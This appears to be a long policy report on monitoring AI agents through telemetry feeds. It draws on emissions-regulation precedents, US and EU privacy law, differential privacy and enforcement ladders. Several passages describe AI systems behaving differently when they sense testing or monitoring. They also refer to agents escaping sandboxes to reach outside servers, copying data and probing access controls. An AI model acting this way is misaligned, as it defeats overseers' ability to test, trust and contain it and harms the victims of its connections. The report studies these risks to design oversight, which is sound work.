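The most direct evidence is in victims' logs. When an agent contacts an outside server, both ends can record the connection. Suppose outside organisations report 40 unwanted connections from one developer's agents in a year, but the regulator finds only 20 of them in the developer's feed. If the recorder had caught 85% of seeded events, it should have caught about 34 of the 40, and chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of 14. Either real events differ from the seeded ones, or someone has been treating the seeded ones differently. Both possibilities would give the regulator grounds to investigate.

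Victims' logs cover only the incidents that victims notice. Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach on its own, whereas anyone could read what the agents posted on the German wiki. The logs are therefore more useful for showing that a feed is faulty than for confirming that it is reliable. Using them also depends on victims being able to tell whose agent was involved.

Cloud records can reveal whole machines that are missing from the feed, like the boilers in China that had no monitors. If a provider bills a developer for 10,000 processor-hours and the runs in the feed account for 7,000, the developer has to explain the other 3,000. Many of the explanations will be mundane, such as idle machines or ordinary web hosting. For a developer with its own data centres, electricity bills could serve as a rough substitute, though they don't show whether an agent or some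 other program used the power.

Outside testing is the closest equivalent to the road tests that caught Volkswagen. Testers would buy ordinary accounts under names the developer doesn't know, give the product realistic tasks and compare the results with the company's official test scores and its feed. If the product misbehaved in 3% of the outside tests but only 0.1% of the official ones, the difference would need an explanation. But testers can't buy accounts on internal research models, so this check would not have covered the systems behind the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. Officials would have to test those with surprise visits to the company.

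### Systems that may respond to measurement

An AI system may change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested or monitored, even though nobody designed it to, and its developer may not know. This differs from a smokestack, which emits the same gas whether or not anyone is measuring it, and from Volkswagen's cars, which behaved differently under test because engineers had written software to make them do so.

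A regulator can conclude less from a clean result for an AI system than from one for a power plant. At a power plant, an honest operator and a sound instrument are nearly enough to make a reading reliable. An honest AI developer could run a careful test with a working recorder and still report a misleading result because the system behaved differently during the test. Penalties for falsification don't address this problem, since the developer hasn't falsified anything.

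Readings from ordinary use are more useful than test results, provided they come from equipment that the system can't alter. The most useful cross-checks are likewise those the system is least able to tamper with, such as a cloud provider's own traffic meter.

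## Securing legal authority and protecting confidential data

Readings from ordinary use show a regulator what an AI system does in practice, but unlike readings of stack gas, they can also reveal what its users said and did. If the agent of 3 March had been working for a private customer, the unknown address could have belonged to a divorce lawyer or an abortion clinic, and the connection log would have recorded the visit even though it contained none of the conversation.

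The legal authority a regulator needs depends on whether it collects counts, metadata or conversations. Counts are totals, such as 40 outside connections in March. Metadata describes individual events without their content, such as the time, address and size of each transfer, and perhaps the customer's account number. Conversations include what users typed or uploaded and what the model answered. In the United States, both the developer and its users may object to collection on different grounds.

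### The developer's objections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a judge's warrant to search a home or business. Courts make an exception for administrative searches, whose main purpose is to enforce regulations rather than investigate crimes.

The Supreme Court limited that exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, vehicles and payment details, and to show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the duty to show the records because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. A subpoena, which an officer can issue without evidence of wrongdoing, would have been enough if the hotelier could contest it first.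 The hoteliers had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and the Court did not rule on it.

A requirement to keep logs and produce them under subpoena therefore looks fairly safe, at least against the developer's own objections. A live feed is harder to fit into *Patel* because each reading is sent before anyone can object to it. Lawmakers could let a developer contest the feed's specification before the feed starts, with no penalties in the meantime. *Patel* doesn't settle whether one review at that stage would cover years of readings.

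Of the data a regulator might require, counts have the best legal support. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from companies about their own compliance, provided the agency had the authority, the demand was not too vague and the information was relevant. A monthly count of connections from a developer's own sandboxes is much closer to such a report than to a police officer's demand to see a hotel's guest register.

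Officials have more freedom in "closely regulated" industries, where owners can expect little privacy. *Patel* listed only four that the Supreme Court had recognised: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others. When truckers challenged the rule requiring electronic logbooks, a federal appeals court held in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016) that trucking also qualified, because it was dangerous and the federal government had regulated it extensively since 1935. The challenge ended in June 2017, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers' appeal (Holland & Knight, 2017).

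The rule still had to be reasonable, and the Seventh Circuit relied on its safeguards. Trucking companies kept the data, officers could look only at the logbook data, and the agency had issued a memorandum limiting use of the data to enforcing drivers' hours. The court reasoned that the search occurred when an officer reviewed the records, not when the device made them. This reasoning supports a sealed store that officials open during an inspection better than a direct feed to the regulator.

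AI developers may be dangerous enough to count as closely regulated, but they lack a long history of regulation, since American laws aimed at frontier AI date only from 2025. A regulator would be unwise to rely on this exception, especially after the charter-boat case.

### How a tracking rule failed

The US government required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that transmitted their position at least once an hour, year-round, with limited exceptions such as when a boat was in port. The requirement applied even when the owner was using the boat for pleasure. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set the regulation aside.

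The government lost mainly on ordinary administrative law. The fisheries statute didn't mention position tracking, and captains already had to report where they were going and what they caught. When the judges asked for an example of an inaccurate report, the government's lawyer couldn't give one. Each device cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, while a typical owner had a net income of about $26,000 a year. The court also weighed the loss of privacy against the rule, and faulted officials for treating comments about the Fourth Amendment as if they concerned only the handling of proprietary data.

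The opinion said the rule "very likely violated" the Fourth Amendment, but expressly left that question undecided. Two of the three judges also concluded that charter fishing was not closely regulated, even if commercial fishing might be. By the same reasoning, a long history of regulating telecommunications would not help a regulator show that AI agents are closely regulated.

An AI regulator could avoid most of these mistakes. It would need a statute that expressly authorises the feed, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which also concerned the monitoring of fishing boats. The regulator could cite the 2026 incidents to show why developers' own reports are not enough. The fisheries lawyer lacked that kind of evidence. The regulator should also answer privacy complaints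 in writing. An agency that overreaches can lose more than the disputed requirement. The captains had mainly objected to the tracking, but NOAA Fisheries, the agency that ran the programme, announced afterwards that the whole Gulf reporting scheme was no longer in effect.

### The users' objections

Users have often had a weak claim to privacy in records companies hold about them. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give a business, such as the numbers they dial or the cheques they write.

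Los Angeles relied on this doctrine when it made scooter companies send it the location of every rented scooter in real time. That requirement is the nearest American precedent for a direct feed. The data did not name riders, but the ACLU of Northern California pointed out in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* that a trip from a home to a therapist's office could identify one. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022) that collecting the data was not a search, because riders had knowingly shared their location with the scooter company and the data covered single trips on scooters that changed hands constantly. The possibility that officials might later work out who was riding did not change the ruling.

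*Sanchez* looks less secure since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google search its location records for phones near a credit union. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even about two hours of one person's phone location is a search. It refused to treat switching on an app's location feature as giving up privacy, which weakens the Ninth Circuit's point about voluntary sharing. The scooter data still differs in other ways from the location records of a phone that its owner carries everywhere.

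Anonymising a feed may also protect its data less than it seems to. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) describes how Google first gave the police anonymised data on 19 devices. The police then asked for more data and account information on all 19, settled for nine only because Google insisted, and eventually obtained three names. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that *Sanchez* left open whether police need a warrant for one customer's records.

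A regulator could make its metadata resemble the scooter trips by giving each agent run a new random label. A permanent account number would instead let officials assemble months of one person's activity, as they could with a phone. To warn a victim on 3 March, an official would need the destination address and the time, but not the customer's name.

Conversations probably deserve the most protection, although the law is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found in May that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. *Chatrie* was about location records, although it compared them to emails and documents that users regard as their own. Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, considers *United States v. Warshak* (2010) the closer authority, because in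 that case an appeals court protected the content of emails held by a provider. Agents complicate the comparison with email. Perkins Coie, a law firm, reported that legal panellists had warned that a user might lose protection when several layers of agents and outside plug-ins handle the same data.

### Statutory limits on disclosure

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, also protects users. It restricts what email, messaging and cloud companies may disclose to any government agency, including a regulator. The agency needs legal process ranging from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data.

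Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argued that prompts and responses are both "contents" under the Act, so the government needs a warrant to obtain them. Courts have long treated web searches and online forms as contents, even though the recipient is a computer. Federal investigators seem to agree, since they cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, though Pfefferkorn conceded that they may have copied the wording from a standard form.

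The Act also limits voluntary disclosure to government, so a developer can't simply volunteer a feed of customer records. It makes exceptions for consent and for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A state law can't override these limits. California has its own statute restricting state agencies' access to electronic communications. The rider in *Sanchez* couldn't sue under it, but the state's attorney general can.

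This table is a rough forecast of how American law would treat each kind of feed.

| Feed | Developer's objection | Users' constitutional objection | Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Weak, if a statute authorises the feed and the developer can contest it first | Very weak, unless the count covers only a few people | Probably doesn't cover totals that describe no particular customer |
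| Metadata, with a new random label for each run | Moderate | Fairly weak, by analogy with scooters | Uncertain, since a labelled run may still be a customer's record |
| Metadata with account numbers | Moderate | Stronger since *Chatrie* | Generally requires legal process or consent |
| Conversations | Strong | Strong | Probably requires a warrant |

The last two columns matter much less for a developer's internal training and testing, because no customer is using the system. As long as the tests don't replay real customers' conversations, a feed limited to these runs would avoid most of the privacy law and still cover cases like the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

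### European data protection and confidentiality

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the regulator as well as the developer. A law requiring the feed can make the transfer of personal data lawful, but the law must be clear and proportionate. Officials may collect only the personal data they need, and must generally delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it.

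The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar demand in 2022. Latvia's tax authority wanted an advertising website to keep supplying details of car advertisements, including sellers' phone numbers, in monthly batches if necessary. The Court held that EU law permits such demands if the data is necessary for a specific purpose and the collection lasts no longer than strictly necessary. An AI feed with no end date could fail this test. Lawmakers could require officials to justify the feed again every year or two.

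In September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This makes random labels more useful, and an AI regulator might benefit if only the developer held the key. But if the regulator could legally demand the key at any time, a court might decide that it did have reasonable means of identifying people.

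Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, to request only data that is strictly necessary, to secure it adequately and to delete it once they no longer need it. These duties protect companies by governing how officials handle information, but they don't give officials the power to demand a live feed.

### Aggregation and minimum group sizes

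The simplest technical protection is to send totals instead of individual records. But a total can identify someone if the group is small. If a feed counts alerts by town and subject, and a village has one alert for questions about illegal drugs, a local official might well guess who asked them.

A minimum group size prevents this by hiding any figure that covers fewer than, say, 10 people. The software also has to stop anyone from working out the hidden number by subtraction. If a county has 52 alerts and two of its three towns have 30 and 19, the third must have three, so the software would also have to hide a second town's figure or the county total.

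The same rule can hide what the regulator is looking for. On 3 March there was one connection, so a feed with a minimum of 10 would have reported "fewer than 10", as it would on a day with no connections or a day with nine break-ins.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result, so that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's data is included. Formally, for every possible set of results,

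probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) measures how much the result can reveal about one person. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

Suppose a developer reports how many users triggered a misuse alert each day. One person can change this count by at most one, so the software can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a width of 1 ÷ ε. With ε = 0.5, the width is 2, and any result is at most about 1.65 times as likely with a person's data as without it. The noise is between −6 and +6 about 95% of the time.

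| True number of users | Range containing about 95% of reported figures |
|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,194 to 1,206 |
| 40 | 34 to 46 |
| 1 | −5 to 7 |
| 0 | −6 to 6 |

The noise barely matters when the count is 1,200, and an official could easily notice if alerts doubled, but the reported figure is almost useless when the count is zero or one. If officials set an alarm for any reading of 7 or more, it would go off on about 2% of days with no affected users and 3% of days with one.

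Daily reports make the problem worse, because someone who sees all of them can average out the noise. In the standard worst-case calculation, the ε values add up. Thirty daily reports at 0.5 give a total of 15, which allows some combinations of results to be over three million times as likely with a person's data as without it. To keep the monthly total at 0.5, the software would have to use an ε of about 0.017 for each report. The noise would then typically range from −180 to +180. Better methods reduce this effect, but frequent reporting still weakens privacy protection.

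If a dishonest developer generated the noise itself, it could subtract 20 from the reported figure on every bad day and blame chance. Approved recording software should therefore generate the noise, and the true figures should be kept in a sealed store for later checks.

These methods protect people, so a feed needs them only when its data involves people. The feed can report exact counts of connections from a developer's own sealed sandboxes to the regulator. For public chatbots, it could report noisy weekly totals, which are accurate enough to track trends in misuse.

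### Analysis inside the developer's system

A regulator can find rare events among customers' agents by writing a query that software runs on the developer's sealed logs, with only the answer sent back to officials. They might ask how many of 5 million customer runs in March included more than 20 failed attempts to get past an access control. If the answer is three, officials have a reason to seek those three records without having seen any of the others.

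Letting officials query the records keeps rare events visible, but someone has to control the queries. A series of narrow queries could identify one user as surely as opening that user's file. An independent reviewer could approve each query, and a permanent record of the queries would let a court check them later. The developer would also learn what officials were looking for, which is another reason to run the queries on records the developer can no longer change.

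Officials should need a judge's approval to move from the answer to a customer's record, and again to move from the record to a name. In *Chatrie*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the police had narrowed their search in stages without a judge approving the later ones. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if the law let it move from counts to conversations without a judge's approval. During an attack, officials could use the destination address to warn the victim at once, then wait for a judge before identifying the customer.

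### Surveillance, trade secrets and security

Civil-liberties groups have good reason to fear that a feed would become a permanent government channel into private conversations. People ask chatbots how to get abortion pills, how to stay safe at a protest and how to leave an abusive partner. EFF, an American digital-rights group, compares chat logs to diaries and argues that people would use AI less freely without privacy protections. Once the channel existed, officials could widen it by changing a setting. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) warned about companies such as Uber and Airbnb passing data on individuals to the government "under the guise of regulatory oversight".

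Police demands have grown in this way before. According to Pfefferkorn, after Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone near a particular place, these rose to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Investigators can also search for people by what they typed. In the 2025 ChatGPT case, they identified the account they wanted by a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*.

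Even a sealed store could reduce privacy, because the developer would have to keep data that it might otherwise delete. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes how Google eventually moved location histories onto users' devices, so that it no longer held the records police wanted. A retention rule for chatbots could prevent developers from making a similar change. Private litigants would want the data too. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a federal magistrate ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* (2026).

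The best reply to the objection is to build a feed with fixed numerical fields, which can't carry a user's words. A statute could also forbid police from using the feed and exclude private chats from the retention rule. Those limits should be in the statute itself, because an agency can withdraw a memorandum like the one on truckers' logbooks. This answers the objection fairly well for counts from agents, but not for conversations, because a future legislature could remove the legal limits and the technical means would already exist. A regulator should leave conversations out of a direct feed and seek a warrant when it needs to see one.

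Developers worry that telemetry would expose trade secrets. If a company's test runs tripled in October, a rival who saw the figures might guess that the company would release a new model by Christmas. Regulators already hold secrets of this kind in many industries, and federal officials who disclose them without authority can face prosecution. To limit what a leak would reveal, the system could also report usage totals a few months late. The live count from sealed sandboxes should normally be zero, so it would be of little use to a rival.

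Security is a more serious problem, because the regulator's database would bring together information about several leading developers. A live record of safeguard uptime, for example, could show an attacker when a filter was off. Leaving the detailed logs with each company would limit what a thief could take. Uptime readings could stay in the sealed store until a fault had ended, unless officials needed to act on them immediately. If a new regulator can't yet protect even this limited data, it should begin with the sandbox counts.

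## Turning readings into enforcement

A company will change its behaviour because of a reading only if it expects a bad reading to have consequences. Under the American Acid Rain Program, a plant with bad readings owes an amount that anyone can calculate from its own figures. In India, factories send live emissions readings to officials who mostly can't use them to penalise anyone.

### The annual settlement in the Acid Rain Program

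EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* describes the yearly schedule. A plant files its last quarterly report for the year by 30 January, and EPA checks that the data is complete and that the plant used substitute values correctly. The plant has until 1 March to buy any allowances it lacks. EPA then freezes the plant's account, deducts one allowance for each ton emitted, and leaves any spare allowances for later years.

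A plant that doesn't have enough allowances owes a penalty:

penalty = excess tons × $2,000 × inflation factor

EPA (2025) set the inflation factor at 2.5265 for 2025 and 2.6001 for 2026, which makes the penalty $5,053 per excess ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The owner must pay "without demand", so the money is due even if EPA never sends a bill.

The U.S. Code also requires the plant to make up the excess by an equal tonnage in the following calendar year, unless EPA allows longer. The owner must propose a plan within 60 days after the end of the year in which the excess occurred. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, each day's delay is a separate violation.

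In the earlier bias example, the plant's monitor showed 10,000 tons, but the plant had to report 10,530 after correcting for low readings. Suppose those figures are for 2026 and the plant holds 10,400 allowances at the deadline.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excess emissions | 10,530 − 10,400 | 130 tons |
| Penalty | 130 × $5,200 | $676,000 |
| Allowances left for 2027, if the plant was due 10,000 | 10,000 − 130 | 9,870 |

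Without the bias correction, the plant would have had 400 allowances to spare. It could also have avoided the penalty by buying the 130 allowances it was missing. The only bidder in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) paid one cent per allowance, and at that price the 130 would have cost $1.30.

Full compliance is therefore not very impressive today. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* reports that every facility in the program held enough allowances for 2022. The figures for 2006 are better evidence because allowances were expensive then. That year's auction raised $144.8 million, according to EPA, compared with $2,500 in 2025. The program covered 3,520 generating units, and EPA's 2006 progress report, *Acid Rain and Related Programs*, found every facility in compliance and no penalty deductions. Even in 2006, though, plants had about 12.5 million allowances in their own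 accounts, including some saved from earlier years, to cover 9.4 million tons.

An automatic penalty can enforce only the limit lawmakers have set. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reported that sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired plants rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025. The law has fixed the annual supply of allowances at 8.95 million since 2010, so plants could cover the 18% increase at almost no cost.

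### What monitors alone did in Gujarat

In 2014 India's Central Pollution Control Board ordered large plants in 17 industries to install continuous monitors. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials largely don't use this data for enforcement. Inspectors can use a reading to decide which factory to visit, but only a sample they take in person can justify a penalty.

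The same researchers had already tested whether live readings help under these rules. For *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (2020), Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in the industrial city of Surat. They randomly assigned 141 plants to install monitors and send readings early, and compared them with 139 that would do so later. Most of the plants were in the textile industry.

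The regulator ranked the early group every week and responded to the worst plants in steps:

1. A plant among the five worst that had also exceeded the limit received a text message and an email.
2. After two such weeks in a row, it received a letter.
3. After three, officials met the plant's managers.
4. After four, inspectors visited and took a sample from the stack.
5. If the sample was over the legal limit, the regulator issued a show-cause notice, a formal demand that the company explain why it should not face a penalty.

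Plants that sent too little data faced the same steps.

The trial found no significant effect on particle emissions, on compliance or on how much pollution-control equipment the plants had, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Stack samples from the two groups averaged 185 milligrams per cubic metre in the final survey. The estimated effect was a fall of about 20, with a 95% interval from a fall of 76 to a rise of 37, which includes a cut of a quarter. Observers who graded the colour of each plant's smoke found no difference either, though smoke colour is a crude guide to emissions.

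About 40% of the operating plants in the comparison group had installed a monitor by the end of the trial, although none was sending data to the regulator. If owning a monitor alone makes a plant cleaner, the trial would have understated the effect. The strongest steps also had little time to work, because site visits began in September 2018 and the final survey started in December.

The steps were weak. A persistent polluter could avoid them by being only the sixth-worst plant, or by having one better week in every four. Nobody could collect evidence for a penalty until an inspector visited, and by then the plant had received several warnings of the visit.

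### What the emissions market added

From September 2019 the Gujarat regulator ran a market in particle emissions for 162 randomly chosen plants in Surat, while 156 others stayed under the old rules. Both groups had to have monitors, so this second trial tested the effect of adding a market to monitoring.

Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram during a period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave plants 80% of the permits free and offered the rest at auction. Plants could then trade permits. At the end of each period, they had a week to buy any they still lacked. A plant that remained short paid 200 rupees for each kilogram its permits did not cover, twice the maximum permit price. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance, which was 200,000 rupees for most plants.

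The regulator enforced this from the first period. One plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456, so it owed 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 excess kilograms. The total was 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The plant had also failed to pay its deposit. The regulator ordered it to close and let it reopen two weeks later, once it had paid both.

| | Monitoring trial | Market trial |
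|---|---|---|
| Plants compared | 141 and 139 | 162 and 156 |
| What only the first group had | A live feed to the regulator, with warnings and visits based on it | A cap on total emissions, tradable permits and fixed fines |
| Could a reading lead directly to a fine? | No | Yes, in the first group |
| Effect on particle emissions | None detected | A fall of 20 to 30% |

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases. The figure would be 97% without the extra permits that the regulator granted after the COVID-19 lockdown, when plants that had been closed were being charged for missing data. Before the market began, only 66% of the same plants met the old limit on the concentration of their emissions, but that was a different test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

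Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to prompt penalties and a formula that left officials no discretion. This is plausible, especially since the regulator could already close plants under the old rules but rarely did. But in the same trial the regulator also lowered the cap from 280 tons a month to 170 and replaced missing data with punitive values, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

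The researchers estimated that the market cut the running costs of pollution control by 11% at the same level of emissions, because plants that could reduce pollution cheaply made more of the reductions. Gujarat has since begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and the neighbouring state of Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

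### Sewage overflows in England

Many English sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe. In heavy rain, storm overflows release some of the mixture into rivers and the sea so that it doesn't back up into homes. Since the end of 2023, water companies have had monitors on all roughly 14,000 overflows. Environment Agency figures for 2024 show 450,398 spills lasting 3.61 million hours in total. Since January 2025, companies have had to publicly report each spill within an hour of its start.

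These monitors record when a spill starts and stops, but not how much sewage escapes. They also can't show on their own whether a spill was illegal, because a company's permit allows some spills, depending on the rain and how much sewage the treatment works was handling. Officials need weather records and flow data to judge each case. With 450,000 spills a year, they would have to judge more than 1,200 a day.

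Enforcement has been slow. In November 2021, after new checks led several companies to admit that they might have broken their permits, the Environment Agency opened a criminal investigation covering more than 2,200 treatment works. It was still running in mid-2025. Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, opened its own investigation at the same time and reached its first decisions in 2025. Its largest fine was £122.7 million, against Thames Water that May, of which £104.5 million was for failures in managing wastewater.

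A fine of that size is serious, but it came three and a half years after the investigation began. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 created a power to impose automatic penalties for some offences, and in October 2025 the government proposed setting them at up to £20,000 each. Automatic penalties should work better for clear breaches, such as failing to report an incident on time, than for cases where someone has to judge whether a storm justified a spill.

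### Three uses for AI readings

No law sets a limit on most readings of AI behaviour, such as the number of refusals, tool calls or permission changes. They are more like sewage spills than tons of sulphur dioxide, which the law does limit. A regulator should therefore decide what each reading is for before collecting it.

Automatic penalties suit duties where the data alone can show whether a company has complied. An AI developer could owe a fixed sum for each day a quarterly file is late, each hour a recorder is down beyond an agreed allowance, or each machine that runs an agent without a recorder. As in the Acid Rain Program, the sum would need to be much higher than the cost of complying, and the developer would owe it without waiting for a bill.

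Charging a fixed sum for misbehaviour itself would work badly. Suppose the law banned outside connections from sealed sandboxes and fined developers $5,000 for each one. An agent that harmlessly tried to download a software update 500 times would cost its developer $2.5 million, but one that copied a hospital's records over a single connection would cost only $5,000. The fine would also encourage developers to classify fewer sandboxes as sealed. Tradable permits make even less sense, because one company's restraint doesn't help the victims of another company's agent.

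Such a connection is better used as a trigger for inspection, because it then only has to justify asking what happened, not prove that the developer broke a rule. Other reasonable triggers would be a sudden rise in failed attempts to pass access controls, a data centre that bills for far more traffic than the developer's gateway recorded, or a recorder that starts missing seeded test events.

India's experience suggests that the law should state what officials may do based on a reading alone. For AI, they should at least be able to demand the run's log and order the developer to pause the run. Readings from a certified recorder should also be admissible as evidence in a penalty case, because otherwise an inspector would have to catch the agent doing the same thing again. The developer should be free to show that the recorder was faulty.

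The remaining readings, such as usage, refusals and total classifier alerts, are trend data, which can help officials decide what to inspect next and, eventually, where to set a limit. In Surat the regulator based its first cap on poor information, then lowered it when the monitors showed it was too loose. An AI regulator could likewise collect a year of readings on permission changes before deciding how many are too many. Trend data is the easiest kind to collect and then ignore, so a named official should have to review it by a fixed date each quarter and publish the conclusions.

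### A response ladder for one connection

A response ladder sets out in advance who must act on a reading, by when, and what happens if they don't. Here is a possible version for the invented case of 3 March, assuming the agent was in a sealed sandbox. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:15, 3 March | The recorder, automatically | Alert the developer's on-call engineer and the regulator's duty officer at the same time |
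| 02:30 | Regulator's duty officer | Acknowledge the alert and phone the engineer |
| 03:15 | Developer's on-call engineer | Explain the connection or pause the run |
| 04:15 | Regulator's duty officer | If there is no convincing explanation, warn the owner of the outside server |
| 02:15, 4 March | Developer's head of security | Give the regulator's case officer the run's full log and a written account |
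| 6 March | Regulator's lead inspector | Question the staff involved and decide whether to search other runs |
| 2 April | Regulator's head of enforcement | Close the case, order changes or begin penalty proceedings, with written reasons |

If anyone misses a deadline, the case should automatically go to that person's superior. Every post also needs a deputy, since the duty officer may be ill and the engineer may be on a plane. The warning at 04:15 requires a list of security contacts that the regulator has prepared and tested beforehand. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email sat for 35½ hours in an inbox for public tip-offs.

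Gujarat escalated enforcement only when a plant had several bad weeks in a row, which would be far too slow for a break-in. The regulator should skip steps when a reading is serious. If the outside server belonged to a hospital, the duty officer should warn the hospital immediately and ask the developer for an explanation afterwards. Weekly steps would be adequate for slower problems, such as a recorder that fails a little more often each month, if a fixed threshold replaced Gujarat's ranking of the five worst plants.

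The regulator could test its own staff with the seeded events it uses to test recorders. It could send 24 a year at random hours, without telling the duty officers, and publish how many they acknowledged within 15 minutes.

### How many people this takes

Settling accounts under the Acid Rain Program takes little judgement, and software does much of the checking, so EPA could do it for thousands of generating units every year. An AI regulator could handle late files and recorder outages in the same way, but the response ladder needs staff on duty day and night.

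One unit of the EU's AI Office reportedly had 36 people in July 2026. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and an employee works perhaps 1,600 of them after holidays, illness and training. Having one officer on duty around the clock therefore takes five or six people, and having two takes 11, almost a third of the unit. The rest would still have to review companies' safety documents, test models, answer questions and run investigations.

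The number of alerts matters even more. In the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, the narrowest design used a classifier limited to attempts to pass access controls, with a second filter behind it. It produced 505 alerts a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, a day's alerts would fill 32 eight-hour shifts. The unit may have grown since July, but even with twice as many staff it would struggle to investigate that many alerts from a single company every day.

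Counting connections from sealed sandboxes should produce far fewer alerts, few enough for a small regulator to handle. The regulator could also arrange for a national cyber agency that already has staff on duty overnight to take the first call, so that the regulator's own specialists can handle the cases still unexplained in the morning. Developers could pay for the extra staff through a fee based on how much computing they use.

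### When the regulator misses a warning

Suppose the duty officer is asleep, nobody phones the developer, and the agent spends the next six hours copying files from the outside server. The regulator would deserve some of the blame, because it had promised to watch for this reading and could have limited the damage. The case for blaming it would be weaker if the only sign had been one line among petabytes of logs that no official had searched. A regulator therefore has a good reason not to collect data it can't examine, since people will reasonably assume it is watching.

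In the United States, it can be hard to hold a regulator legally liable for mishandling warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business before his fraud collapsed in 2008. The agency's inspector general documented its failures in detail. Investors sued the government, but federal appeals courts ruled against them because the law protects officials' discretionary decisions, including decisions about what to investigate.

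In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that that protection doesn't cover an official who disregards a specific, mandatory instruction. If a ladder requires a phone call by 02:30, a victim might have a better chance of suing over a missed call than Madoff's investors had, though the victim would still have to meet the other requirements for suing the government. This risk could tempt a regulator to write "as soon as practicable" instead of a specific time. Lawmakers could remove the temptation by setting the deadlines in the statute and deciding there whether victims may claim compensation.

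The regulator's failure should not reduce the developer's responsibility. The developer built the agent, chose to run it and received the same alert. Without a clear rule, though, its lawyers might argue that it had already told the authorities everything through the feed. The statute should therefore specify that sending a reading neither counts as official approval nor replaces the developer's own duty to stop the agent and warn the victim.

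## Combining telemetry with inspections, audits and incident reports

Telemetry can show that an AI agent contacted an unapproved server at 02:14, but not why engineers hadn't blocked access to that server or whether they knew the agent could reach it. Officials have to get those answers from people and documents through inspections, audits and incident reports, each of which can miss things.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
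|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Events that somebody defined in advance, including ones the company hasn't noticed | Anything outside the specification, and the reasons for an event | Building and testing recorders, and staff to respond |
| Incident reports | The causes of events that the company has recognised | Events that the company missed, misjudged or described badly | A few hours of staff time per report |
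| Audits | Weak controls, missing recorders and broken promises | Changes after the auditor leaves | A skilled team for weeks or months |
| Supervision, including inspections | Unexpected problems and poor judgement | What staff hide or don't know | A permanent expert team for each large company |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment, and who ordered it | Problems that no insider notices or dares to report | Little for the regulator, but possibly a career for the insider |

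### The case for supervision

Supervisors have broad rights to information and discretion over what to ask for. Advocates of this approach argue that the more predictable a report is, the more easily a company can improve its figures without reducing the risk. In an invented example, if a company lowered its count of unapproved connections by adding entries to its approved list, a supervisor could notice that the list had grown from 50 entries to 4,000 and ask who had approved the new ones.

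Standard data also leaves out unexpected events. OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki for weeks before the company acknowledged it. A supervisor who met managers regularly might have heard about it sooner, even if no data feed included what agents posted online.

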